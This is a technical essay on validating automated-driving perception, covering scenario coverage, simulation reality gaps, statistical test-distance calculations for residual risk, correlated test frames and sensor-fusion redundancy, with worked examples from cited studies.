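When a layout makes the robot violate a safety limit, Hodge and colleagues label it an Area 3 scenario, meaning unknown and hazardous. But each layout contains only the fields the engineers chose, which are positions, sizes, orientations and tile numbers. The loop could never reveal that a laser scanner misses black fabric, because the format has no field for fabric.

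The label is still defensible, because a scenario can be unknown to the developers even if every parameter in it is familiar. If the search finds a dangerous cluster that nobody had tried, the engineers can retrain the robot on it. However, a falling number of such clusters is not evidence that few unknown triggering conditions remain, because the search covers only the parameters it started with.

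Varying known parameters can still reveal causes of failure that engineers did not know about. *Scenic* (2020), which introduced a language for writing scenarios, started from one image on which a car detector failed. The researchers wrote variants that kept most of the scene fixed, and found that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed to the failure. Retraining on varied scenes with the same features improved the detector, while ordinary alterations of the single image made it worse.

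The parameters also limit how engineers can describe a failure. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach* (2019) automatically derived rules for when a detector fails on video game images. The simulator did not supply some features, including the difference in direction between the two cars, so the researchers had to add them before any rule could mention them.

Image generators are a partial exception because they can produce details that nobody specified, but someone still has to notice what the failing images have in common and check that it occurs on real roads. WM-Cov therefore also records whether each generated outcome is admissible as test evidence.

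### Noise limits for each manoeuvre

A search over known parameters can also show how much of a known condition the system tolerates. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of NVIDIA asked whether a driving model tolerates the same amount of image noise in every situation. They tested Alpamayo R1, an open model with ten billion weights that turns camera images into a planned path and a short written explanation.

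They altered 1,996 recorded clips of real driving in eight ways: random noise at strengths of 10, 30, 50 and 70, darkening, brightening, and artificial fog at two densities. The noise limit was the highest strength at which the average error of the planned path stayed within 15 percent of its error on the clean clips. This limit was 50 for all clips together but varied between manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Path error on clean clips | Noise limit | Severe deviations |
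|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 6.8% |
| Stopping at a signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 8.8% |

The last column covers only cases in which the alteration changed the model's written explanation, and gives the share of those in which the new path was very far from the path on the clean clip. The model planned paths for recordings and did not drive, so these cases are not collisions.

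Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights remain visible through noise because of their high contrast, while following a vehicle requires a continuous estimate of distance. But if the model misjudges a signal, it may go instead of stopping, which changes the path drastically. Two manoeuvres with the same noise limit can therefore carry very different risks, as passing and stopping at a signal do in the table, which is a good reason not to rely on average error.

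The noise limits are less convincing. The 15 percent allowance amounts to 37 cm for stopping at a signal but only 20 cm for lane keeping, so it is larger where the model is already less accurate. Across all the classified clips, the average error at noise strength 70 was 2.214 metres. That is half a centimetre over the permitted 2.209, and it makes the overall limit 50 instead of 70. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeatedly resampled the clips, stopping at a signal kept its limit of 70 in only 56 percent of the samples. They conclude that the data rule out setting one limit for all scenarios, but the evidence suggests this without proving it.

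### What a simulated sensor gets wrong

Adding noise to a real image keeps the scene real, but a full simulator has to compute the entire image, including the effects of materials, windscreen, lens and sensor chip. In the low-sun test, it must reproduce how sunlight scatters in the lens and washes out the back of the standing car. If the simulated glare is too mild, the detector passes a test it would fail on the road, and if it is too harsh, engineers waste time on a failure that does not exist. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call these outcomes false confidence and false alarms.

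Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. A planner mostly needs positions and speeds, which even a crude simulator can supply exactly.

One way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to compare their sensor data. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared data from physical tests with data from full simulation and from mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with virtual objects. On a scale where 1 means identical images, the simulated camera images scored 0.21 and the mixed ones 0.93. Much of this improvement is expected, because a mixed image is largely real.

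Other studies compare detector performance. *DriveE2E* (2025) found that detection got worse between real and simulated data, and attributed this more to the sensor data than to the surroundings. It notes similar gaps between real datasets recorded with different vehicles and sensors, so real data from another car is also an imperfect reference. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) studied event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of taking whole images. Detectors trained only on simulated events did poorly on real ones, and performance improved almost linearly as the share of real training data grew.

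A simulator can match a detector's real-world error rate without reproducing the same errors. Suppose a detector misses the car in 100 of 1,000 real scenes and in 100 of their simulated copies. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, the detector will miss the car in both versions of only about ten scenes. The simulator then gives the right miss rate but does not help identify which scenes are dangerous.

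A network can also produce the same output for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared 96 real road images with synthetic counterparts from each of ten image generators. They used three trained networks, which estimated the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small pixel change that would shift a network's output by a set amount. The changed pixels showed which parts of the image the output depended on.

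On a further 60 image pairs, agreement between the outputs was almost uncorrelated with agreement between the maps, with rank correlations of −0.07, −0.05 and −0.02 for the three networks. The maps are noisy, however, and producing them by another method changed the ranking of the generators for two of the networks. The outputs also did not agree well. Even for the generator whose images came closest to their targets, the drivable areas in the real and synthetic images overlapped by only 38 percent on average.

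Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap and found that 76 percent propose ways to reduce it. Only 61 report more than one of four kinds of measurement (sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). Most of these studies therefore cannot show whether a more realistic image changes the result of a test.

### Do the scenarios cover the operational design domain?

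A safety case based on scenario tests usually depends on the claim that the scenarios cover the operational design domain. That claim is true only if the scenario language can describe everything that matters, the tests weight each condition realistically, and the car behaves predictably between the tested values.

A scenario description can plausibly be complete for a planner, whose inputs are largely the positions, speeds and road geometry that a scenario lists. A camera network receives millions of pixel values, and scenarios omit many of the things that affect them, such as dust on the windscreen or the sheen of a particular paint. The detector may therefore find the car in one test and miss it in another with the same listed values. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can enumerate every driving situation. Betschinske and colleagues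 write that a description covering every real-world influence is probably impossible.

Testers can shorten the list of scenarios by using generic shapes instead of specific objects. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, used cubes of various sizes as obstacles and recorded whether the vehicle stopped or crashed. This suits a sensor that measures shape, but a network trained on photographs may respond very differently to a cube than to a wardrobe that has fallen off a lorry. Engineers can also estimate how many scenario types are missing from their recordings, but the estimate covers only types that differ in the features they use to describe scenarios.

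Scenario tests deliberately include more danger than ordinary driving, so engineers have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs on the road. Suppose half the tests take place in low sun, and the invented detector from the earlier example misses 10 percent of the cars in those tests and almost none in the others. It then misses about 5 percent of cars overall. If low sun occurs in 1 percent of real approaches, weighting reduces this to the 0.11 percent calculated earlier. If it occurs in 3 percent, the rate is 0.31 percent, nearly three times as high, even though the test results are the same.

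For a learned detector, engineers may not know which conditions they need frequencies for. Weather records show how often the sun shines, but not how often a pale car stands in the glare on a wet road. Road tests remove the need to estimate each frequency separately, but measuring rare failures requires driving very long distances.

Scenario testing relies on a system behaving smoothly between the tested conditions. Stopping distance grows steadily with speed, so a car that stops with plenty of room from 60 and 80 km/h will also stop from 70. A detector's performance may not change so smoothly. Suppose engineers test sun heights of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 degrees, but the detector fails only within a range two degrees wide. If that range is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 16 degrees, there is about a one in two chance that it falls between two tested heights and every test passes.

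*Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work showing that testing on a regular grid of values can miss scenarios more critical than any on the grid. Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022) examined the choice of discrete test values for neural networks in *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*. Betschinske and colleagues report that smoothness does not hold in general and that a survey found no method for ensuring it.

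Heavy glare may hide a car for many video frames in a row, but a detector can also miss a car in a single frame and then find it again when the car's score is close to the detection threshold. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, calls this "detector flicker". It keeps a recently confirmed object for at most two missed detections, because allowing five or eight left outdated boxes in place and reduced accuracy.

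The NVIDIA study's evidence of sudden changes is more ambiguous. When an alteration changed Alpamayo's explanation, the path moved about five times as far on average as when the explanation stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also fitted a mixture of bell curves to sort these deviations into six bands, which they interpret as evidence of discrete outcomes. But several bell curves will also fit a smooth distribution with a long tail, so the bands alone do not prove that the model jumps between outcomes.

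Engineers who choose test values at random instead of on a grid do not need to assume that the detector behaves smoothly between tested values. If 300 random low-sun approaches produce no miss, the miss rate is below about 1 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. But this bound applies on the road only if the random draws match how often each kind of approach occurs there, and if the simulated glare affects the detector as real glare would.

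## Estimating residual risk from test data

If a detector passes 300 randomly chosen low-sun approaches, engineers can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than one car in a hundred in low sun. Whether that miss rate is good enough depends on how often cars meet low sun, how often a miss ends in a crash, and how many crashes the manufacturer will accept. Under ISO 21448, engineers first set the acceptable number of crashes, then work back to the amount of testing.

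### Choosing an acceptance criterion

The risk principles that ISO lists set numerical targets in different ways. For a positive risk balance, engineers must estimate how many collisions the function will prevent, and for GAMAB they need the rate of a comparable system. MEM starts from mortality statistics. Railway engineers put the lowest natural death rate, that of older children, at about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allow a new technical system to add no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. For someone who spends 300 hours a year in a car, this limit equals one death per 30 million hours.

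The ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) principle sets no numerical limit on risk. Engineers must show that any further risk reduction would cost far more than it is worth, which is difficult if they do not know how much risk is left. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that they should therefore quantify software reliability where they can, although this will not be practical in every case. A team that merely follows a standard may overlook worthwhile improvements.

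ISO's example for unintended braking, which Betschinske and colleagues analyse in detail, uses human driving as the benchmark. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles cover in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If a country's vehicles drive 700 billion km and have 70,000 such collisions, the limit is one unintended braking per 10 million km. ISO suggests a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, which makes the limit stricter, and engineers can add a safety factor. The comparison is strict because it treats every false braking as a collision, but lenient because it ignores that the brake will not prevent every rear-end collision.

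A collision rate averaged over all roads is too lenient a target for a function that drivers use only on motorways, where there are fewer collisions per kilometre. Betschinske and colleagues know of only one principle outside ISO's list, "effectively no fleet incidents", which is far stricter if taken literally. A million cars that each drive 200,000 km cover 200 billion km, so allowing even one expected incident over the fleet's lifetime means a rate 20,000 times lower than one per 10 million km.

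### The distance without an event

Suppose that hazardous events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. Their number over a distance d then follows a Poisson distribution, and a car whose rate is exactly the acceptable rate A has a probability of e^(−Ad) of driving that distance without an event. The engineers want such a car to pass by luck with a probability of only α. Setting e^(−Ad) equal to α and solving for d gives the validation target:

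d = −ln(α) / A

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. If the limit is one event per 10 million km, the car must drive about 30 million km without an event. A hundred test cars, each driving 500 km a day, would need 600 days.

A pass means that a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing, not that the car is acceptable with a probability of 95 percent. Good cars also often fail the test. A car with one event per 30 million km is three times better than required but has a 63 percent chance of failing. A car ten times better than required still fails about one time in four.

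After an event, the team cannot keep driving until the average looks acceptable. If it repeats the whole test, the probability that a car at the limit passes at least once rises from 5 to almost 10 percent. The team can instead decide before the test how many events to permit, but the required distance grows to about 47 million km for one event and 63 million km for two.

ISO 21448 does not set the confidence level, which has a large effect on the required test distance. The car in the example needs 10 million km at 63 percent confidence and 46 million km at 99 percent. Betschinske and colleagues write that moving from the 67 percent in ISO's example to 99 percent multiplies the distance by 4.6. By the formula, 4.6 is the factor from 63 percent, and the factor from 67 percent is about 4.2.

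The derivation also assumes that test driving resembles customers' driving. Thirty million kilometres driven in midsummer provide little evidence about a winter commute into the sun, even though they all count fully in the formula.

### Rates that testing cannot reach

The best-known application of this calculation to automated driving is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. In 2013 the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that automated cars are no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that automated cars are 20 percent better takes about 5 billion miles, because the two death rates are then close and harder to tell apart. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use *Driving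 to Safety* as their main comparison in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993 for systems such as flight controls, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Testing one unit would take about 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 units at once would take 114 years.

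They also examined the popular shortcut of fixing each bug as it is found and extrapolating the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first correction to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

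Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, with a rule of thumb. If engineers start with no preference among possible failure rates and a system runs for some time without failing, it has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest".

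These arguments are convincing for aircraft, but targets for cars are often less extreme. Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure in 10 million hours. One event per 10 million km is one in 125,000 hours at 80 km/h, and the US road death rate is about one in 3 million hours at an average of 30 mph. If each of the 3,791 vehicles in Waymo's flood recall drove 200 miles a day, together they would cover 275 million miles in about a year. But the cars would already be in service by then, and their software would probably have changed several times.

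### Counting precursors and triggers

Engineers can shorten the test by counting an event more frequent than harm, such as false braking. False braking causes a collision only if another vehicle is close behind and its driver cannot react in time. The acceptable rate of false braking is therefore the acceptable rate of collisions divided by the probability that a false braking event causes one.

The Hyundai recall gives a rough idea of the probability that a false braking causes a collision, since four of the 376 reports described a collision from behind. If one false braking in a hundred causes a collision and the limit is one collision per 10 million km, the car may brake falsely at most once per 100,000 km. The zero-event distance then falls from 30 million to 300,000 km. The one-in-a-hundred estimate is uncertain because many drivers never report a brief false braking. Betschinske and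 colleagues also warn that such probabilities can depend on the system. For example, a car that brakes falsely under motorway bridges will do so at high speed and often in traffic. If several hazardous behaviours can lead to the same harm, their combined collision rate must stay within the limit.

Engineers can also split the hazardous behaviour itself, an approach that ISO includes in an annex:

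rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the trigger × probability of failure given the trigger

Suppose the limit for missing a standing car is one miss per 10 million km, and a vehicle encounters a standing car in low sun every 10,000 km. It can then miss one of the 1,000 such encounters in 10 million km, so the allowed miss rate is 1 in 1,000. The zero-event formula, applied to encounters instead of kilometres, requires about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss.

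A car driven at random still needs 30 million km to encounter the trigger 3,000 times, so the engineers reduce the driving only if they can stage the encounters or seek them out. On a test track they might manage twenty a day while the sun is low, and finish in 150 suitable days. On public roads they could choose westbound commuter routes at dusk, where they would need 300,000 km if the trigger occurs every 100 km.

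Staged encounters are not a random sample of real ones. Three thousand runs towards the same silver hatchback mostly measure how well the detector handles that hatchback on that stretch of track. To use the result in the formula, engineers have to vary the car, the road and the light roughly as they vary in traffic.

The trigger rate is also an estimate, with its own uncertainty. If engineers count 100 triggers in a million kilometres, the true rate could be as high as one per 8,200 km at 97.5 percent confidence. If they also use 97.5 percent confidence for the miss rate, they need about 4,500 encounters without a miss, and their overall confidence is at least 95 percent. But they can count triggers using weather records and data from older cars, since the frequency of low sun does not depend on the detector.

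A system with many triggers needs much more testing. If ten triggers share the limit equally, each may cause one event per 100 million km, and the test for each grows from 3,000 to 30,000 encounters. The engineers must also reserve part of the limit for triggers that nobody has listed.

Betschinske and colleagues describe a variant for false braking in which engineers count how often the software wrongly predicts a collision and estimate how often such a prediction triggers braking. Wrong predictions may be frequent enough to count over a reasonable driving distance. To estimate how often they trigger braking, engineers can replay recordings from older cars, but only if the recordings produce the same kinds of wrong prediction as the new car's sensors would. There is no established method for showing that they do.

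### Splitting the miss rate over conditions

Once engineers have a limit on misses, they can estimate the miss rate separately for each condition and add up the results, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give the example of a simulated car approaching a stopped car. The simulated car drives at up to 40 km/h, and its detector processes laser-scanner data ten times a second. The tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and in the worst case another five frames without braking make a collision unavoidable. A collision therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, and one approach has at most 55 frames.

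Salay and colleagues tested the detector on frames from KITTI, a collection of recorded road scenes, and separated crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 metres) from the rest.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that share, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
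| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses in an approach | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3 percent of the total, but they contribute 89 percent of the combined bound of about 1 in 10,000 approaches. The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes than in ordinary ones, and the bound for crowded scenes is higher only because 67 frames leave more uncertainty. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the upper bound on that rate would fall from 11 to about 5.9 percent, and crowded scenes would add little to the combined bound. The team can therefore use the split to decide which data to collect next.

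Salay and colleagues assume one approach to a stopped car every 500 metres, so their bound is one collision per 5,000 km. That rate is 2,000 times the limit in the braking example, though they made several cautious assumptions. For example, they count every approach with 14 misses as a collision, although two separate groups of nine misses would be harmless.

By contrast, their assumption that the detector misses each frame independently tends to understate the risk. They doubt this assumption because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If all the misses came from such cars, the bound for ordinary scenes would be about one approach in 15 instead of one in 87,000.

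A more recent method, described by Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) in *CUBICS*, splits a detector's performance by weather and time of day and updates each estimate as field data arrive. In their test, a camera detector found 65 percent of 24,650 labelled people overall. It found 65 percent on clear days, 58 percent on rainy nights, and five of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

Even this small sample suggests that fog is a problem. A standard calculation puts the true detection rate in fog at dawn or dusk between about 8 and 45 percent, well below 65 percent, if the 22 people count as independent trials. If most of them appear together in a few images, the evidence is much weaker. For trucks on foggy nights, the data contain a single example, which the detector missed. The method still estimates a detection rate of 33 percent, because it starts from an assumed 50 percent and one miss lowers the estimate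 only partway to zero. Herd and colleagues report a high uncertainty alongside such estimates, and a safety case should include it.

### Frames are not independent tests

Splitting test data by condition does not show whether a target met in one condition also holds in another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this with laser-scanner detectors built from four separately trained copies of a network. A detection is uncertain when the copies disagree about the object's position or have little confidence that it exists, and the system rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The target limits the average share of wrong detections among those the system accepts.

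Patel and Jung chose the threshold on recordings from one condition, using a method that guarantees the target at 95 percent confidence for similar data. They then applied the same threshold in another condition. They transferred thresholds between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between two datasets with separately trained detectors. They used a statistical test to classify each result as target met, target not met or undecided. They set target limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent, and added looser limits of 5 and 10 percent to see when the test could give a definite result.

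Counting every frame as an independent test gave a pass or fail in 168 of 240 cases. Thresholds chosen for near objects or clear weather often broke the 10 percent limit when applied to far objects or rain, while thresholds transferred the other way met it. Counting each continuous recording as one test gave a pass or fail in only five cases, all of them passes at the 10 percent limit, which is ten times looser than the loosest target.

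The second count is so much less informative because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. One of the datasets, nuScenes, has 6,019 validation frames, but they come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, with half a second between frames. Consecutive frames show many of the same cars in the same weather. If a reflection on a wet road makes the detector report an object that isn't there, the same error may occur in most of that scene's frames.

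A zero-event formula for separate trials gives the minimum number of independent recordings:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − limit)

For a 1 percent limit, Patel and Jung need 299 recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, because the test uses a smaller α. The total is 667 recordings for each condition, even if none contains a wrong detection. nuScenes has only 24 suitable scenes in daytime rain, and KITTI has 45 recorded drives in total. At 20 seconds each, the 667 recordings would total less than four hours, but each has to come from a separate occasion.

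Counting by recording may be too strict. A common approximation estimates the number of independent frames by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per recording and ρ is the correlation between them. With 40 frames per scene, the 6,019 frames are equivalent to about 1,200 independent frames if ρ is 0.1, and about 290 if it is 0.5. Patel and Jung leave measuring this dependence to later work. They also note that some nuScenes scenes come from the same continuous log, so the number of independent tests could be below 150. Until someone measures the correlation, there is no good reason to count frames rather than recordings in a safety case.

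The frame counts also show that a detector can meet a target without being useful. The transferred thresholds that met the 1 percent limit kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections. One threshold rejected almost every detection, so hardly any frame had an accepted detection that could be wrong. Each rejected car is a miss for the planner, so Patel and Jung call for a second target on missed objects.

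The rain results also show a weakness in a common performance measure, which is how well an uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections. The score separated them about as well in rain as in clear weather (0.856 against 0.844, where 1 is perfect). But wrong detections were more common in rain, and their average share among accepted detections rose from 9 to 17 percent. A team that tracked only the separation measure would have missed this increase. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

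### Starting from prior confidence

The zero-event test does not use what the engineers knew before testing. In Bayesian statistics, they begin with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate is, and update it with the test results. Betschinske and colleagues show that a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives the same distance as the zero-event formula. The Jeffreys prior, also popular, puts more weight on low rates and reduces the 30 million km in the example to about 19 million. This reduction comes entirely from the choice of prior, and the review rightly concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test.

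Zhao and colleagues try to avoid this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a limited belief, for example 90 percent confidence that the car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. With no failures in testing, the least favourable prior puts the 90 percent exactly at the engineering goal and the remaining 10 percent just above the acceptable limit. For 95 percent confidence, the distance is approximately

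d = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

where θ is the prior confidence, ε the engineering goal and p the limit. With a θ of 90 percent, the cars need 69 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. With a θ of 10 percent they need 476 million.

At 95 percent prior confidence, the formula gives a distance of zero. The method makes the inference cautious, but the result depends heavily on θ, which has to come from evidence about the design. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem, which engineers can verify by conventional means, might supply that evidence. This seems reasonable for a subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop, but less so if it relies on the same learned detector to detect when it should stop.

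The method can also be much stricter than the classical calculation. After 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles to support a claim that the vehicles are 20 percent safer than human drivers, compared with about 5 billion in the RAND study.

Zhao and colleagues also consider software updates, which matter for networks that engineers retrain often. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, B needs about 19 million miles, and at 80 percent confidence it needs about 170 million. An 80 percent belief that a retrained detector is at least as good is therefore of little use, even when the old detector has a long record without deaths.

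All of this assumes that successive miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and applies the conservative method to an assessor who doubts independence. Its surprising result for automated vehicles is that failures during testing can allow confidence in the safety bound to approach certainty as miles accumulate.

### Ten ways to drive less

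Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten methods for reducing test driving. They rated each on whether engineers can calculate the reduction, what could invalidate the result, what is still missing before engineers can use the method, and how much access to the system it needs. The table lists the main problems.

| Approach | How it saves driving | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the harm limit into a limit on behaviour | Counts a more frequent event | Probabilities may depend on the system |
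| Split behaviour into trigger and response | Tests each part separately | Data from older systems may not fit |
| Use redundant channels | Sets an easier target for each channel | Works only if dependence between channels is known |
| Lower the confidence level | Shortens the formula's distance | Weakens the claim |
| Test sequentially | Allows a decision at any time | Rarely shortens the minimum distance |
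| Use Bayesian statistics | Adds earlier knowledge | No agreed way to choose the prior |
| Drive high-yield routes | Meets more triggers per kilometre | No tested way to correct for the choice of route |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Uses frequent, milder events | Depends on the measure chosen |
| Replay old recordings | Reuses past driving | New sensors produce different data |
| Test by scenario | Replaces kilometres with chosen situations | No agreed threshold for coverage |

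In sequential testing, the team checks the evidence continuously and stops when it is strong enough. The best-known method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, lets the team continue after an event without starting again. But at 99 percent confidence, its minimum distance is shorter than the zero-event test's only if the team accepts more than a 92 percent chance of failing a car that is better than required.

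The near-miss approach uses extreme value theory. Engineers measure, for example, the smallest gap to another vehicle in each encounter, fit a curve to the smallest values and extrapolate to a gap of zero. Studies of ordinary traffic have used this method to predict collision rates consistent with crash statistics, from much less driving than the zero-event test needs. It works well when collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. A detector that causes slightly late braking produces small gaps, but one that loses a pale car completely may not, because its other approaches all end with a comfortable gap.

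Results from high-yield routes, such as the westbound roads at dusk, need the same kind of weighting as scenario tests. Importance sampling could provide it by giving an encounter less weight the more over-represented it is relative to ordinary traffic. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied importance sampling to test driving on roads, where a route differs from normal traffic in many ways at once.

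They found that every approach had substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, but the negative result is more credible because Continental, a supplier that would benefit from less test driving, funded the work. They think engineers could also combine approaches, and suggest that replaying recordings from high-yield routes might work together with a split into trigger and response. They expect scenario tests to play a growing part, but engineers will still need recorded traffic to check for missing scenarios.

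## Sensor fusion and the independence of sensor errors

Most manufacturers cannot drive enough test kilometres to prove that a single detector almost never misses a stationary car. Many engineers therefore add a different kind of sensor, hoping that a radar or laser scanner will detect a car that the camera misses. Combining the sensors' data, called sensor fusion, helps more when the sensors fail at different times.

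### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light arrives from each direction and in which colours. It is the only common car sensor that can read a sign or tell a red traffic light from a green one. It does not measure distance, so software must infer it, for example from a car's size in the image. Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing the echoes. It also measures how fast an object is moving towards or away from the car, because relative motion shifts the echo's frequency. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. A pulse that bounces off a car 60 metres away returns after 0.4 microseconds.

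| Sensor | Strongest at | Weakened by |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Recognising what an object is | Low sun, darkness, fog, spray, a dirty lens or windscreen |
| Radar | Distance and speed in most weather | Coarse angles, stray reflections from metal, heavy rain |
| Lidar | Distance and shape | Fog, snow, spray, very dark or mirror-like surfaces |

Fog droplets scatter both visible light and laser light, so fog weakens the camera and the lidar together. Car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres and passes through fog almost unhindered. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) names strong gusts of rain and poorly reflecting objects as conditions that could make several sensors err at once.

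Radar can also miss the standing car in low sun, but for a different reason. To a car moving at 80 km/h, a standing car, a sign and a bridge ahead all approach at 80 km/h, so their speed doesn't distinguish them. A radar beam two degrees wide covers about two metres at a distance of 60 metres, so the radar may not show whether an echo comes from the lane or from beside it. Some radar software ignores stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges. With such software, the radar gives little help in detecting the standing car when the sun blinds the camera.

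*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions the sensors cover, not by the number of sensors. It adds that a capability can be available overall but insufficient in one region around the vehicle. For instance, a car with a front radar and a roof lidar may have only the lidar to detect a cyclist beside it.

### Early, middle and late fusion

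In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software compares the resulting lists of objects. In early fusion, one network receives the raw data from all the sensors and produces a single list. In middle fusion, separate networks turn each sensor's data into a map of intermediate features, and a shared network then detects objects from the combined maps.

Early and middle fusion can use weak evidence. Suppose the camera detector gives the pale car a score of 0.3, the radar detector gives it 0.4, and both thresholds are 0.5. Late fusion that compares only the finished lists misses the car because neither list includes it. A shared network could learn that a faint edge and a faint echo in the same place usually mean a car.

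Late fusion makes it easier to see which sensor failed, and engineers can test each channel separately. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, point out that a single network fed by all the sensors has no separate channels whose error rates engineers could combine, so they can only test the whole network directly.

A shared network can also come to rely on one sensor. Lidar measures distance and shape directly, so in clear weather training may reduce the loss fastest by using the lidar and making little use of the image. The network then scores well on average, but when spray blocks the lidar it may miss a car that is clearly visible in the image. Engineers can check for this by blanking one sensor at a time. If a network misses 0.1 percent of cars normally, 0.2 percent without the camera and 40 percent without the lidar, it relies almost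 entirely on the lidar. Blanking is a lenient test, though, because a sensor in fog usually delivers misleading data rather than none.

Fusion can therefore improve accuracy without providing redundancy. *Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018) notes that a fused system can lose either its depth information or its ability to classify objects when a visual sensor fails. The racing car it describes uses the camera and the lidar independently to estimate the colour and position of the track markers, so it can keep driving with either sensor alone. Berk and colleagues likewise exclude from their calculations sensor combinations in which a camera classifies an object and a radar locates it, since neither sensor can replace the other.

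### Either sensor, or both

With late fusion, engineers have to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. If one sensor's report is enough to make the car brake, it misses an object only when every sensor misses it, but it also brakes for every sensor's false alarms. If all the sensors must agree, the car brakes for a false alarm only when every sensor reports it, but it misses any object that even one sensor misses.

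*Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes the general case, in which a car has n sensors and accepts an object when at least k of them report it. The car accepts a non-existent object if at least k sensors make the same false report, and it misses a real object if at least n − k + 1 sensors miss it. The table applies this rule to sensors with independent errors that each miss 1 in 1,000 objects and report a non-existent object in 1 in 1,000 empty scenes.

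| Rule | Misses per million objects | False alarms per million empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two sensors, either suffices | 1 | 1,999 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1,999 | 1 |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 3 | 3 |

The two-out-of-three rule works badly in fog, though it looks like the best compromise, because the camera and the lidar can both miss a car and outvote the radar that detected it. For rules that require agreement, the figures in the false alarm column are, if anything, too high, because two false reports must also be in roughly the same place to count as one object. However, steam can produce an edge in the image and a cluster of lidar points in the same place.

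The car could slow gently when one sensor reports an object and brake hard only when two agree. This makes a false alarm less dangerous without ignoring a lone report.

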